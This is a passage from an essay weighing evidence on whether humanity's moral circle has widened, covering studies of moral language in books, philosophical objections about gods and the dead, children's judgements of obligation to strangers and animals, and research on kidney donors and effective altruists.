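Books provide some evidence of moral attitudes from before polling began. Researchers can now search millions of them for changes in moral language, but two of the largest studies seem to contradict each other.

Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, measured how closely words for various beings go with words for concern. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the company it keeps. A program reads a large body of text and adjusts the numbers until words that occur in similar surroundings, such as *fork* and *knife*, point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two words then shows how close they are, from −1 to 1. For each of 84 words, such as *sister* or *foreigner*, the researchers calculated

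score = average cosine with words of concern − average cosine with words of indifference

where the first list includes *care*, *help* and *sympathy*, and the second *apathy*, *disregard* and *neglect*. If *sister* had an average cosine of 0.30 with the first list and 0.22 with the second, its raw score would be 0.08. The researchers then standardised the scores within each decade, using their standard deviation. The embeddings came from the English part of Google Books, about eight million books, with a separate set for each decade from the 1830s to the 1990s.

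Scores rose over time, with a slope (β) of .12 (95 percent confidence interval .05 to .18). If β is a standardised slope, as it usually is, scores rose by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation over the whole period. Scores differed much more between kinds of being.

| Category | Examples | Average score, all decades |
|---|---|---|
| Family | mother, nephew | 1.48 |
| Ingroup | neighbour, colleague | 0.80 |
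| Animals | dog, cow, shark | 0.62 |
| Marginalised people | pauper, Jew, disabled | 0.29 |
| Environment | river, forest | 0.26 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, stranger, invader | −0.49 |

Leach and colleagues tested whether concern had grown mainly at the edge of the circle or throughout it, and found some support for both. Words for marginalised people rose faster than words for family and ingroup (β = .25, interval .02 to .47), and ended up level with ingroup words. But when the researchers ignored the categories, they found no difference in growth between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring words. Outgroup words still had the lowest scores. If every score rises by the same amount, strangers remain as far behind family as before, and the slope of Ruiz's cone doesn't change.

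The rise remained after the researchers accounted for a general increase in positive language about these beings (β = .09) and for changes in how often the words appear (β = .14). Using shorter word lists, they also found it in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts (β = .13 in both).

It is less certain that the score measures moral concern. Animals score higher than marginalised people, so either English-language authors have cared more about sharks and cows than about paupers, or the score picks up something besides moral concern. For example, farmers take care of cows, and the list of concern words includes *concerning*, which often means "about". A second analysis with different words for care gave similar results, which helps, but it doesn't rule out that the words describe looking after something rather than moral concern for it.

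Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He counted moral words in 15 million books from 1800 to 2000, in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. His word lists came from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which psychologists compiled to study several kinds of moral concern. Words about care, harm and fairness counted as universal, and words about loyalty and authority as communal. His measure is

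net universalism = percentage of universal words − percentage of communal words

In all six corpora, the net figure (universal minus communal words) fell by two to three standard deviations between the first decade of the 19th century and the last decade of the 20th. These units differ from those of the 0.4 for the embeddings. Jetter's standard deviation measures how much one corpus varies over time, and that variation is small, so a slight change in word use can amount to two or three standard deviations. In American English, universal words went from 0.39 to 0.33 percent of all words and communal words from 0.65 to 0.72 percent, so the net figure fell from −0.26 to −0.39. In a book of 100,000 words, that is about 60 fewer universal words and 70 more communal ones.

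Jetter still found the long decline when he removed the three most common universal words, when he limited the sample to 6,000 books a year, and when he looked only at fiction. Purely universal language declined in every corpus, while communal language rose in four and stayed roughly flat in German and Italian. Net universalism rose again in the second half of the 20th century in French, Italian and both kinds of English. Jetter suggests this may be why commentators who grew up in those decades believe the circle is expanding.

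He also tested whether reason or religion predicts universal language. As proxies, he counted causal words such as *because* and *effect* for reason, and words such as *holy* and *worship* for religion. He then compared year-to-year changes, allowing for differences between languages and for events that affected all of them in the same year. When causal words became more frequent, so did both universal and communal words, with almost identical coefficients of about 0.61. Yet a 10 percent rise in causal words accompanied a 5.6 to 5.8 percent fall in the net measure. When religious words became more frequent, communal language declined slightly and universal language showed no clear change, so a 10 percent rise in religious words accompanied a 0.3 to 0.4 percent rise in the net measure.

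Jetter infers that reason may promote both kinds of morality, though he describes these results as correlations. Even as correlations, they provide little evidence about reasoning, since a pamphlet defending slavery can also use "because" many times. If publishers brought out more argumentative books in some years, those years would show more causal words and more moral words of every kind, whether or not anyone had reasoned their way to a new moral view.

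### How both results can be right

Jetter's study measures how common moral words are, and the embedding study measures which beings those words are associated with. For example, a million words of text from the 1830s might contain 4,000 words of care, 40 of them close to a word for the poor. A million words from the 1990s might contain only 3,000 words of care, but 90 of them close to a word for the poor. Words of care would then be rarer overall, but more of them would appear near a word for the poor. Both findings would be correct, and the second is closer to what people mean by an expanding circle.

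Another problem with Jetter's measure is that nearly half of its universal list consists of fairness words, which don't reliably rise and fall together. *Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) used the same dictionary to track 304 moral terms in English books from 1900 to 2007, scaling each term so that the year it was most frequent counted as 100. Before looking at trends, the researchers split each of six sets of words at random and checked whether the halves rose and fell together. Five sets had reliabilities of .90 or more, but the two halves of the fairness set had a correlation of −.82, meaning that one tended to fall when the other rose. A total for fairness words is therefore very weak evidence of change over time.

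Words on the other lists don't always express the values they are meant to measure. The harm set includes *kill* as well as *care*, and Wheeler and colleagues found that its use rose noticeably around both world wars. A novel about a massacre therefore adds to the universal total. The loyalty set includes *foreign* and *immigrant* as well as *family* and *nation*, so a plea for kindness to immigrants adds to the communal total, which Jetter subtracts. Use of loyalty words as a whole rose throughout the century, but words such as *group* and *nation* rose only until about 1970 and then declined somewhat, while words such as *enemy* and *immigrant* rose steeply from the mid-1960s. More writing about immigrants could mean more hostility towards them or more sympathy, and the count can't distinguish the two.

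The use of harm words declined slowly until about 1960 and rose steeply from about 1980. This is closer to Jetter's late upturn than to the steady growth in the embedding study. None of these measures shows moral vocabulary in English books becoming steadily more universal since 1800.

In *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026) tried to get closer to what people in the past associated with a concept. When psychologists ask people today what *smoking* brings to mind, many answer with words such as *unhealthy*, *addiction* and *bad*. Nobody collected such answers in 1850, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate them from historical texts. Their framework, HistMoral, scores more than 20,000 concepts for moral relevance, which is roughly the share of a concept's associations that are moral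 terms, and for whether those associations are positive or negative. Its estimates correlate at about .67 with the answers of living people.

In this framework, *killing* has high moral relevance because people condemn it. Countries and alliances gain moral relevance when they are at war, while their associations become more negative. A group can therefore become more associated with moral language because people have started to hate it. A researcher who only looks for moral words near the group's name could mistake this for concern and conclude that the moral circle has expanded.

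All studies of books have other limits. Authors are not a representative sample of the population, and the mix of books in Google's collection has changed, with more scientific writing in the 20th century. The people who write have also changed. If poor women begin to publish novels about poor women, books will contain more sympathy for them even if no existing author has changed their mind. Embeddings also handle denials badly, since "The foreigner deserves no sympathy" puts *foreigner* next to *sympathy* just as a kind sentence would. They can also miss sympathy conveyed through description. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is thought to have changed attitudes to slavery by describing it vividly, which requires few words like *concern*. Finally, what a society writes may not match how it behaves, since people can write tenderly about animals while eating more of them.

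### Gods, ancestors and others who have left

Gwern objects that whether the circle seems to have expanded depends on which candidates are considered. Considering only people, animals and landscapes leaves out supernatural beings, which were close to the centre of the circle in many ancient societies and have almost all left it. Herodotus tells of a messenger who reported meeting the god Pan on the road. Pan had complained that Athens neglected him, and the Athenians listened respectfully and made amends. States consulted oracles before major decisions and gave gods land, artworks and food. Animals connected to the divine were protected too. Many cultures held snakes sacred, for example, but snakes have since lost that status.

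The dead have also lost much of the moral consideration they once received. Greek and Roman families made offerings at ancestral tombs and regarded their land partly as a trust for the dead and the unborn. Later Europeans dug up thousands of Egyptian mummies and ground some of them into paint. Gwern takes another example from Richard Dawkins: William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, largely so that its members would pray for his soul, and he provided ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers to do so. The choir still flourishes, but the college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for its founder. English common law forbids most trusts that would carry out a dead person's wishes for ever.

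Believers in an expanding circle seldom count any of this as contraction, because they don't think gods or ghosts exist. Gwern complains that they call the circle's growth moral progress, but when it shrinks they define whatever is now outside as unreal or as never having mattered.

The obvious reply is that people who stop believing in a being haven't stopped caring about it. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that people who stopped executing witches only because they stopped believing in them have made no moral advance, just as a man isn't humane for setting no mousetraps if he thinks there are no mice. By the same reasoning, an atheist isn't callous for making no offerings to the gods. Gertler (2019), in *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, accepts this reply in the case of gods, and it seems right.

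But Lewis's rule applies to apparent expansions of the moral circle as well as apparent contractions. Suppose a 17th-century anatomist cuts up live dogs because he thinks they are machines that feel nothing, and his grandson stops because he has learned that they feel pain. By Lewis's rule, the grandson's knowledge has grown but his moral concern is no wider than his grandfather's. Some famous expansions were partly changes in factual belief like this one, since slaveholders and others often claimed that the people they mistreated felt less pain or had lesser minds. The reply therefore answers the objection about gods by giving up some of the evidence that the circle has expanded.

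A person whose sympathy had always responded to apparent suffering would widen their moral circle on learning that more beings suffer, with no change in disposition. This is what we would expect if the instincts themselves generalize. But it assumes that the false belief that those beings didn't suffer came before the indifference to them. People who profit from another's suffering have a reason to believe that it isn't real, so the belief may be a result of their indifference.

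The reply also fails to account for several of Gwern's examples. Most people still profess some religion, and Gwern notes how little they let it interfere with business. In Iceland, protests on behalf of elves may delay a building project, but they don't stop it. The dead are a better example, because everyone agrees that William of Wykeham existed and on what he wanted. Whether he still has interests that the living can harm is a philosophical question that no discovery has settled. One can defend the change in attitude, but the dead have still lost moral standing they used to have.

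Gertler gives four reasons why a group may lose regard. People may stop thinking that it exists or could matter, their morality may not cover it, they may find new ways to exploit it, or they may become more hostile to it. He doesn't think the first necessarily counts against the expanding circle. He says the same of exploitation, because earlier people would presumably have built factory farms if they had known how. That is a reasonable defence of modern attitudes, but if one is measuring treatment, animals are still treated worse, whatever the reason.

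Growing hostility towards a group is the clearest case of a shrinking moral circle. Gertler mentions attitudes to Muslims among some groups since 2001 and the treatment of American prisoners. Gwern cites a US Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008, compared with 931 cases that officials had substantiated. Gwern also cites an account that puts the number of men in solitary confinement on any day at 50,000 or more. A commenter on Gertler's summary replies that Western prisoners were probably worse off in the past. That may well be true, but nobody has comparable figures for 18th-century gaols. The estimates show how badly a society can treat people whose legal rights it recognises, but they don't establish whether that treatment has worsened.

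The dispute about abortion shows that people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the moral circle has grown, because they start with different views of who could belong in it. Another commenter argues that fetuses very closely resemble the standard cases of exclusion, because the stronger party benefits, denies that the other is a person or feels pain, and faces a victim with no political representation. Gertler replies that some people see an early fetus as morally like a plant, and that others would call abortion rights an expansion because women gain freedom. The law has also moved back and forth. Rome's Twelve Tables required fathers to kill badly deformed newborns, and later Roman law forbade infanticide, though the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people ignored the ban.

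### Today's values as the yardstick

People who say that the moral circle has expanded generally have in mind a list of beings based on the values they hold now. But the history they are judging produced those values. If history had gone differently, people would hold other values and might be glad that it had led to them.

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Imagine 20 kinds of being, and a society that always counts exactly ten of them. Every century it drops one kind at random and admits another at random, so its circle never grows. A historian at the end takes the ten kinds that her own society counts and checks how many of them earlier centuries counted too. Looking back n centuries, she will on average find

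5 + 5 × 0.8ⁿ

of the ten. That gives 9 for a century ago, 8.2 for two centuries ago and about 5.5 for ten centuries ago. From her point of view, a thousand years of aimless drift look like steady progress from five or six kinds of being to ten. A historian from the beginning of the period, using his own list, would have seen an equally steady decline.

Real moral change isn't random, but the calculation shows that growth measured against today's list is no evidence of growth overall. Defenders sometimes reply that every field judges its past by present standards, and that everyone still agrees medicine has improved. The comparison is limited, because a medieval physician wanted his patients to live and so could have recognised a better treatment by his own standards. A medieval monk who saw Wykeham's college today might instead object that its fellows cared about chickens and had abandoned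 a soul in purgatory.

Elizabeth Anderson, whom Blunden and Lane quote, asks how we can tell "in a non-question-begging way" that our morality has improved, which means without assuming that present morality is correct. She and Philip Kitcher propose judging the method by which people reached a view. A debate about slavery that excludes the enslaved is likely to go wrong for much the same reason as a drug trial in which the manufacturer chooses which patients to report. If later societies heard from everyone affected and tried alternatives in practice, their conclusions deserve more trust. *Trust the Process* discusses a related proposal by Rahel Jaeggi, who sees moral progress as a process of learning from experience that blocks certain kinds of regression.

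Blunden and Lane sympathise with Anderson and Kitcher but think that their method assumes its conclusion. Giving everyone's perspective equal weight makes sense only to someone who already believes that all human beings have equal moral standing, and for most of history few people believed this. Blunden and Lane instead defend the belief by its effects. Norms that apply to everyone help large numbers of strangers cooperate, and work best when people accept them for their own sake. They acknowledge that this defence is meant to give people confidence in universalism, not to prove it true. The defence also gives us little reason to include those who can't cooperate with us, such as pigs and people of the 25th century.

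The historical premise is only that concern now reaches strangers, animals and people not yet born, which can be true whether or not the change is an improvement. A fair test needs a list of candidates chosen without regard to who is already in the moral circle. A list of all living people who have been born will do for most purposes, although opponents of abortion would object to leaving out fetuses. If the circle were merely drifting, groups on the list would lose their place in it about as often as they gained one. In the law of the past two centuries, some groups have been terribly excluded, and Nazi Germany's treatment of Jews is the worst known case. But far more groups have gained legal recognition than lost it, and most of those gains have lasted.

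A fixed list of animals would also include some that have lost moral concern, such as sacred species. If strangers and animals are chosen as the test because concern has visibly reached them, and cases where it has receded are left out, the expansion of the moral circle can't be used to judge how reliably human social instincts generalize.

### Which kinds of expansion the evidence supports

The best-supported expansion is in the legal standing of humans. It is wide and has happened in many countries, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on interpreting word counts. There is also strong evidence that stated attitudes have become more inclusive toward some groups, such as racial minorities in the United States, but it covers only the decades in which pollsters have asked. Gwern thinks that describing more than about the past five centuries as a period of ever wider inclusion requires cherry-picking,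 and the polls and book studies don't go back far enough to refute that.

Evidence from language suggests that English words of concern have become modestly more closely associated with words for other beings, with a larger increase for marginalised people. It doesn't support a general growth in universal moral language, and words for outsiders are still the least closely associated with words of care.

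The law now covers more animals, but it doesn't protect them much more strongly. The evidence that moral concern has expanded is weaker still for people not yet born. Gwern found no good evidence that concern for them has grown, and a commenter on Gertler's summary suspects that farming societies, in which families lived by inherited land, thought harder about their descendants than we do. However, wanting to help whoever is alive in 500 years is different from caring about one's own descendants. That attitude may be newer, but few people hold it so far.

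Evidence about treatment is the most mixed, because it includes the numbers of farmed animals and the size of aid budgets as well as the end of legal slavery. It also matters most to those at the edge of the circle. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* discusses whether attitudes or behaviour should decide who is inside. The choice largely determines whether hens count, since many people now include them in their attitudes but very few do in their behaviour.

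## How far concern reaches in young children and in exceptional altruists

Laws, polls and word counts can show that a society's concern has widened, but not whether an inherited drive widened it. Studying people in whom other causes are weak, or in whom the drive seems unusually strong, can help answer that question. Five-year-olds have heard few moral arguments and have had little time to absorb local customs. The drive seems unusually strong in the few adults who give a kidney to a stranger. If social instincts widen concern on their own, small children should care about strangers and animals without much prompting, and the most sympathetic adults should have the widest moral circles.

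### Whom children think one has to help

In Lawrence Kohlberg's influential theory of moral development, children begin with self-interest, move on to the rules of family and society, and reach universal principles only by reasoning. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *When development constricts our moral circle*, argue that moral concern sometimes narrows as children grow up. They review studies of children aged roughly five to ten and conclude that the younger ones give less weight to kinship, distance and species than older children and adults do. Most of the central studies are by the four authors themselves.

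In *How development and culture shape intuitions about prosocial obligations*, Marshall and Gollwitzer (2022) questioned 1,140 children and adults in Germany, the United States, India, Japan and Uganda. The children heard stories in which a child was hungry or had fallen over while the child's parent, a friend or a stranger stood by, and were asked whether that person was obliged to help. In all five countries, the youngest children generally said that parents, friends and strangers were all obliged to help.

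Views diverged by country among older children. In Germany and the United States, they thought that only parents had to help. In India and Japan, they generally still thought that friends and strangers had to help too, and in Uganda they were even more likely than the younger children to think so. Marshall and colleagues stress that no group began with a narrow view and later widened it. That is true, but the Ugandan children's view started broad and widened further with age, so growing older doesn't by itself narrow the circle.

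Marshall and Gollwitzer point out that all the characters in these stories had the same ethnicity and presumably lived in the same community, so participants may have seen even the strangers as members of their own group. A five-year-old who expects help from an unknown neighbour has extended that expectation beyond kin, though perhaps not much beyond their own community.

Marshall and Wilks (2024), in *Does Distance Matter*, moved the stranger further off. They showed 207 American children aged five to nine, and a similar number of adults, pairs of people who didn't know each other. Some pairs lived within walking distance, while others would have needed an aeroplane to meet. The experimenter explained that one can help people far away, for instance by giving money, and then asked whether one person "would have to" help the other if she needed it. These are the estimated chances of a yes:

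| Participants | Near, first study | Far, first study | Near, second study | Far, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger children | 41% | 26% | 65% | 53% |
| Older children | 16% | 3% | 45% | 12% |
| Adults | 5% | 0.9% | 15% | 4% |

In every column, the younger children were the most likely to say that help was required, though in the first study most of them still said it wasn't. Whether they care less about distance depends on how one measures the gap between near and far. In the first study it was 15 percentage points among the younger children, 13 among the older ones and 4 among adults, so by this measure the bias doesn't seem to grow with age. As a ratio, however, the gap was larger among the older children, who were about five times as likely to require help nearby as far away, compared with about one and a half times for the younger children. Marshall and Wilks compared odds,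 which behave like the ratios here. When they pooled the two studies, the younger children also distinguished near from far, but less sharply.

The second study also divided the characters into two invented groups, the Prembalts and the Strizzers, who wore different shirts, ate different food and played different games. The chance that a younger child would say a character had to help another was 67 percent when both belonged to the same group and 43 percent when they did not. Marshall and Wilks had not expected group membership to matter to the younger children. The preference for help within the group did not clearly vary with age. So young children's concern, though broad, weakened at the group boundary, about where the football fans' sympathy did.

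The question in these studies measures obligation, and a person can care about strangers while believing that helping them is optional. Only about 5 percent of adults in the first study thought that someone had to help a stranger living nearby, but presumably most would have approved of helping and many would have done it. The children's reasons suggest that this belief is much of what changes with age. Older children tended to say things like "everyone gets to choose what they want to do". Younger ones talked about how bad things were for the victim, and one explained that "when people are very, very sad, then another person has to help them". That answer is about as close as these studies come to showing a drive to help, because the child reasons directly from someone's distress to the need for help, without any rule about who that person is.

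### Dogs, pigs and clever monkeys

Children differ most from adults in their concern for animals. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom (2021) told children aged five to nine that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. Participants could also say they couldn't decide.

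When asked to choose between one human and one dog, 35 percent of children chose to save the human, 28 percent chose the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85 percent chose the human. Most children chose two dogs over one person, and 71 percent chose a hundred dogs over one person. Even with a hundred dogs, 61 percent of adults chose the person, although the paper's abstract states that almost all did. Both children and adults were less willing to save pigs than dogs, though most children still chose ten pigs over one human.

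Some simple explanations for the difference between children and adults fail. Children who just preferred larger numbers would have saved ten plates over one person, and the result held when the researchers excluded those who did. Personal fondness for dogs doesn't fully explain it either, since children answered in much the same way when asked which boat a "Mr. X" who always does the right thing would save. Children and adults also gave similar ratings of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can suffer, so the difference doesn't come from beliefs about what animals feel. The anatomist who cut up dogs because he thought they were machines could have been corrected with a fact, but these children and adults agreed on the facts and still weighed humans and animals differently.

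It is less clear that the circle contracts during childhood. Wilks and Caviola found no reliable change between the ages of five and nine, which suggests that the shift comes later, probably in adolescence. Work by Karri Neldner and colleagues found mixed changes with age. Children of about four put more animals at the very centre of their circle than ten-year-olds did, but the older children in Neldner's 2018 study cared about a broader range of beings overall.

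In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked whether adults favour humans because of their species or their intelligence. They told American and Spanish children aged six to ten about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very intelligent and others much less so, though all could feel pain equally. When choosing between saving a person and an equally intelligent monkey, American adults averaged 0.62 and children 0.14 on a scale from −1 (everyone saves the monkey) to 1 (everyone saves the person). In Spain, the averages were 0.60 and 0.18. Children therefore seem to give less weight than adults to species itself.

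When the Spanish participants faced dilemmas that set one individual against five, children and adults no longer differed significantly. Adults were evenly split between one less clever person and five less clever monkeys, which is hard to reconcile with the Americans who would let a hundred dogs drown. The set-ups differ, and people may set aside some of their ordinary commitments when answering a fairy tale about snow. But if adults' answers depend this much on the framing, the children's answers may not reflect settled values.

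### The case for a narrow start

Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn, two psychologists known for their experiments with babies, think that early altruism is selective. In *Not Noble Savages After All* (2018), written with three colleagues, they grant that infants have some moral sense, since babies notice and favour kindness between other people. But when young children give, they favour familiar people over strangers, their own group over others, and themselves over everyone. On this view, the admirable parts of adult morality come from culture and reason. The two camps overlap, since Julia Marshall was one of the three colleagues and Bloom helped run the boat study described earlier.

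The evidence from infancy is mixed, as *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) shows. At five to six months, babies prefer to look at a face that has just spoken their own language or accent. At ten months, they prefer to take a toy from a speaker of their own language. Between nine and twelve months, they prefer characters who resemble them, and even favour those who harm dissimilar characters. Three-year-olds distribute more to siblings and friends than to strangers.

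One-year-olds help unrelated strangers achieve their goals, with no clear benefit to themselves. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, who ran experiments of this kind, think children start out helping fairly indiscriminately and become choosier about whom they help. Three-month-olds look more at a helpful puppet than at an obstructive one. By about 15 months, infants look longer at an unequal division than at an equal one, which suggests that they expected equality.

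Much of this second list concerns what babies expect of others or whom they like to watch. The helping is real behaviour, but picking up a dropped object for a stranger takes a toddler almost no effort. It shows that the impulse to help doesn't require kinship, but it is little evidence of whom children favour when kin and strangers compete for the same thing. In the few experiments that test this, children usually favour kin and friends.

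Graham and colleagues conclude that each person has one force pulling concern toward close others and another pushing it outward. They think either force can come from feeling or from argument, and so reject Singer's view that instinct pulls inward and reason pushes outward. People can feel compassion for a stranger without any reasoning, and philosophers have argued that people owe more to their own families. If this is right, infant studies can't settle whether human concern begins narrow or wide, because both tendencies appear within the first year or two. Graham and colleagues also acknowledge that even infants have had time to learn, so an early tendency needn't be innate.

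### Judging, giving and repeating what adults say

Bloom and Wynn mostly have conduct in mind, which Marshall and colleagues chose to leave aside, and this explains some of their disagreement. A five-year-old who says that a stranger has to help is assigning a duty to someone else and gives up nothing himself. When researchers ask children to hand over stickers, older children are often more generous to strangers, and they give up more of their own to correct an unfair division. *How cultural norms shape childhood development* (2026) reports on a study of more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 from the United States, Canada, Peru, Uganda and the Shuar of Ecuador. Younger children tended to be self-interested, and children followed local norms more closely as they got older. But other experiments find that children grow more discriminating with age, and Marshall and colleagues consider the behavioural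 evidence too unclear for firm conclusions. For now it is quite possible that small children, like Singer's students, have broad views about who should be helped but give little themselves.

Marshall and colleagues offer three explanations for the breadth of the children's judgements, and none of them gives much support to the claim that an instinct generalizes. One is that young children may be repeating what they have been taught. Parents and teachers tell them to be kind to everyone, partly because a simple message is easier to understand, and children learn the exceptions only later. Young children in five countries gave similar answers, which is some evidence against this explanation, unless adults in all five teach the same simple rule.

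The suspicion that upbringing shapes children's concern is stronger for animals. Wilks and Caviola note that city children in rich countries meet animals mainly in friendly, humanlike form, and often don't know where meat comes from. Children who were regularly around dogs were also more inclined to save dogs over humans. On a scale from about −15 (always the dogs) to 15 (always the humans), they averaged −2.26, against 2.40 for other children. A smaller second study found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Perhaps living with a dog directs an inherited sympathy toward a new object, as Byrnes's model would predict. If so, extending that sympathy to animals depends on contact with them, or at least on repeated exposure through picture books.

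A second possibility is that the children don't fully understand what people give up by helping. Someone who hasn't yet learned that time and money run out has little reason to refuse anyone. The Spanish study gives this slight support. Adults reliably chose to save five less clever people over one very clever person, while children showed no reliable preference, even though every individual was human. Children may also know what a friend is without understanding the special duties that adults attach to friendship, and know that an aeroplane goes far without understanding how hard it is to help someone on the other side of the world.

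Even if young children are genuinely ready to help anyone, this might resemble the herring gull's early tolerance of strange chicks. A small child in an ancestral band met few outsiders and had little to give away, so there was little selection pressure for choosiness. Marshall and colleagues mention a similar theory, in which children first acquire a motive to help and only later the means of regulating whom they help. Both the early breadth and the later narrowing would then be part of the ordinary evolved design.

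The child studies still give an optimist some support. Many children express concern for strangers and animals before they could follow an argument for it, which counts against the idea that argument has to create this concern from nothing. How this concern changes afterwards seems to depend a good deal on where the children grow up.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Unlike the child studies, research on adults can examine people who have made a large sacrifice for a stranger. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, studies people who have donated a kidney to someone they didn't know. The operation is painful, carries a small risk of death and brings no payment, and donors often never learn who received the organ. In *Neural and Cognitive Characteristics of Extraordinary Altruists* (2014), Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 such donors. Compared with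 other adults, the donors had a larger right amygdala, which responded more strongly to frightened faces, and they were better at recognising fear. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the reverse. The sample is tiny, and the scans came after the donations, but the result is what one would expect if donors were unusually sensitive to other people's distress.

Vekaria, Marsh and colleagues (2017), in *Social Discounting and Distance Perceptions in Costly Altruism*, looked at how donors' generosity falls off towards the edge of the circle. In tasks of this kind, people imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, with the closest at number 1 and someone they hardly know at number 100. They then choose between a larger sum for themselves and a sum shared with the person at a given place on the list. Their choices usually fit the curve

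v = V / (1 + kN)

where v is what they will forgo for the person at place N, V is what they would forgo for someone at no distance at all, and k is how steeply their generosity declines. Donors' generosity declined more slowly than other people's. To see what a lower k does, take two people who both have a V of $80, one with a k of 0.05 and the other with a k of 0.01. For the person at the top of the list they would give up about $76 and $79, which is practically the same. For the hundredth person the first would give up about $13 and the second $40. These values are invented, but they show that two people can treat their best friends alike and still differ enormously in how they treat a near-stranger.

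*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 organ donors, 119 effective altruists and 176 ordinary adults. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar, wherever the beneficiaries live. They openly base their concern on an impartial principle, which makes the comparison useful here. Both groups of altruists expressed more concern than ordinary adults for outsiders, stigmatised people, the more sentient animals and even villains. The donors cared about their friends and family as much as ordinary adults did, while the effective altruists cared about theirs somewhat less.

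The effective altruists were also more willing to accept harm to a few people for the benefit of many, scoring about one standard deviation above ordinary adults. The donors showed no such tendency. Law and colleagues see the donors' altruism as closer to compassion and personal ties, and the effective altruists' as closer to calculation. But the donors also endorsed impartial beneficence, the principle of doing the most good regardless of who benefits, more strongly than ordinary adults. Some may have held this principle before they gave, and others may have adopted it afterwards to explain what they had done.

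### Loyalty as a help or a hindrance

Law and colleagues found in all three samples that people who scored higher on loyalty to their group tended to be *more* favourable to helping others regardless of distance, and they were often more favourable to helping where it does most good. The researchers had expected loyalty to go with narrow concern, as most theories of moral values predict, and loyalty to family did. The result for group loyalty fits Edmund Burke's claim in 1790, quoted by Graham and colleagues, that love of "the little platoon we belong to in society" is the first link in a chain leading to love of country and of mankind. The psychologist Jamil Zaki similarly defends empathy as a feeling that favours people close to us but that we can learn to extend further. Bloom replies that empathy helps to start wars because it makes our own side's dead children matter so much more to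 us than the other side's.

The new result doesn't settle this argument. Much of the "giving" that group loyalty predicts consists of attitudes and hypothetical choices. In the one task with real money, a single randomly chosen decision sent one dollar to charity. Group loyalty predicted better-aimed donations in that task among ordinary adults, fell just short of doing so among organ donors, and did not among effective altruists. The analysis held family loyalty and five other values constant, so it compares people who are equally devoted to their families but differ in their devotion to the group. A second questionnaire, which measures loyalty more generally, gave nearly opposite results among the altruists. Organ donors scored above ordinary adults on the first questionnaire but below them on the second.

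Law and colleagues suggest that altruists may be thinking of something like humanity when they answer questions about their group. If so, the questionnaire partly measured how wide their moral circle was, so it is unsurprising that their answers predict broad concern for others. Testing this would require an experiment that tells people which group to think of.

### Exceptional people and ordinary drives

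The kidney donors are probably the best evidence that drive-based care can reach a stranger even when helping takes real sacrifice. Their sympathy seems strong, most of them belong to no movement that encourages kidney donation, and they act for someone they have never seen or heard. They also support the prediction that the most sympathetic people should have the widest circles of concern, but effective altruists complicate it because their circles are at least as wide. Law and colleagues cite earlier work which found that effective altruists stand out for deliberate reasoning, while the donors stand out for empathy. Strong sympathy seems to be one route to wide concern, but evidently people can also reach it another way.

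The donors probably tell us little about sympathy in everyone else. In the United States, only a few hundred people a year give a kidney to a stranger, out of a population of more than 300 million. The underlying disposition is more common than that figure suggests, since most people have never considered the operation and millions give blood, which also goes to strangers. Still, if sympathy varies as height does, a large population will include a few extremely sympathetic people whatever the typical person is like. Their existence shows that human sympathy can extend that far.

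The donors plausibly have the same drive as everyone else, with a lower k. Marsh's findings fit this, since they show a stronger ordinary response and no new kind of response. If that makes the donors evidence of how well the human drives generalize, then people with a higher k are evidence too. They include people with psychopathic traits, at the other end of Marsh's scale, whose ancestors lived in the same small bands and who presumably share most of the same genes. They also include the large majority in between, whose generosity falls steeply long before the hundredth name on the list.

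## Whether reasoned argument widened the circle

Effective altruists mostly reach their wide circles by applying a principle. Singer, whose writing inspired their movement, thinks humanity as a whole did something similar. He argues that kin selection and reciprocity gave our ancestors a limited willingness to help, which reasoning then extended to strangers and animals. If he is right, the instincts were only the starting point, and the wide circle is poor evidence of how far those instincts generalize on their own.

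### From a quarrel over nuts to the interests of animals

Suppose a member of an early human band says that she may take the nuts others have gathered but nobody may take hers. A dog can treat two strangers differently without explaining why, but her companions can talk, and they will ask her why the two cases differ. "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy them, since any of them could say the same, so she needs a reason that the whole band could accept.

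Someone who is among the best fighters might argue, out of self-interest, that the best fighters deserve more nuts. But she must then also accept that any equally good fighter should get as many, and that she should take fewer herself once she grows weaker. Singer calls this requirement disinterestedness, and the rest of his account builds on it.

For a long time people reason only within custom. They ask whether a case falls under a customary rule, as English judges do with precedent, without questioning the rule. Then they learn that other peoples have other customs. Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks how much he would have to pay them to eat their dead fathers, and asked some Indians, who did eat their dead, how much they would take to burn them. Both groups refused in horror. Anyone who learns such stories will find "it is our custom" a weaker reason, and may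 start to ask, as Socrates did, what justifies the custom.

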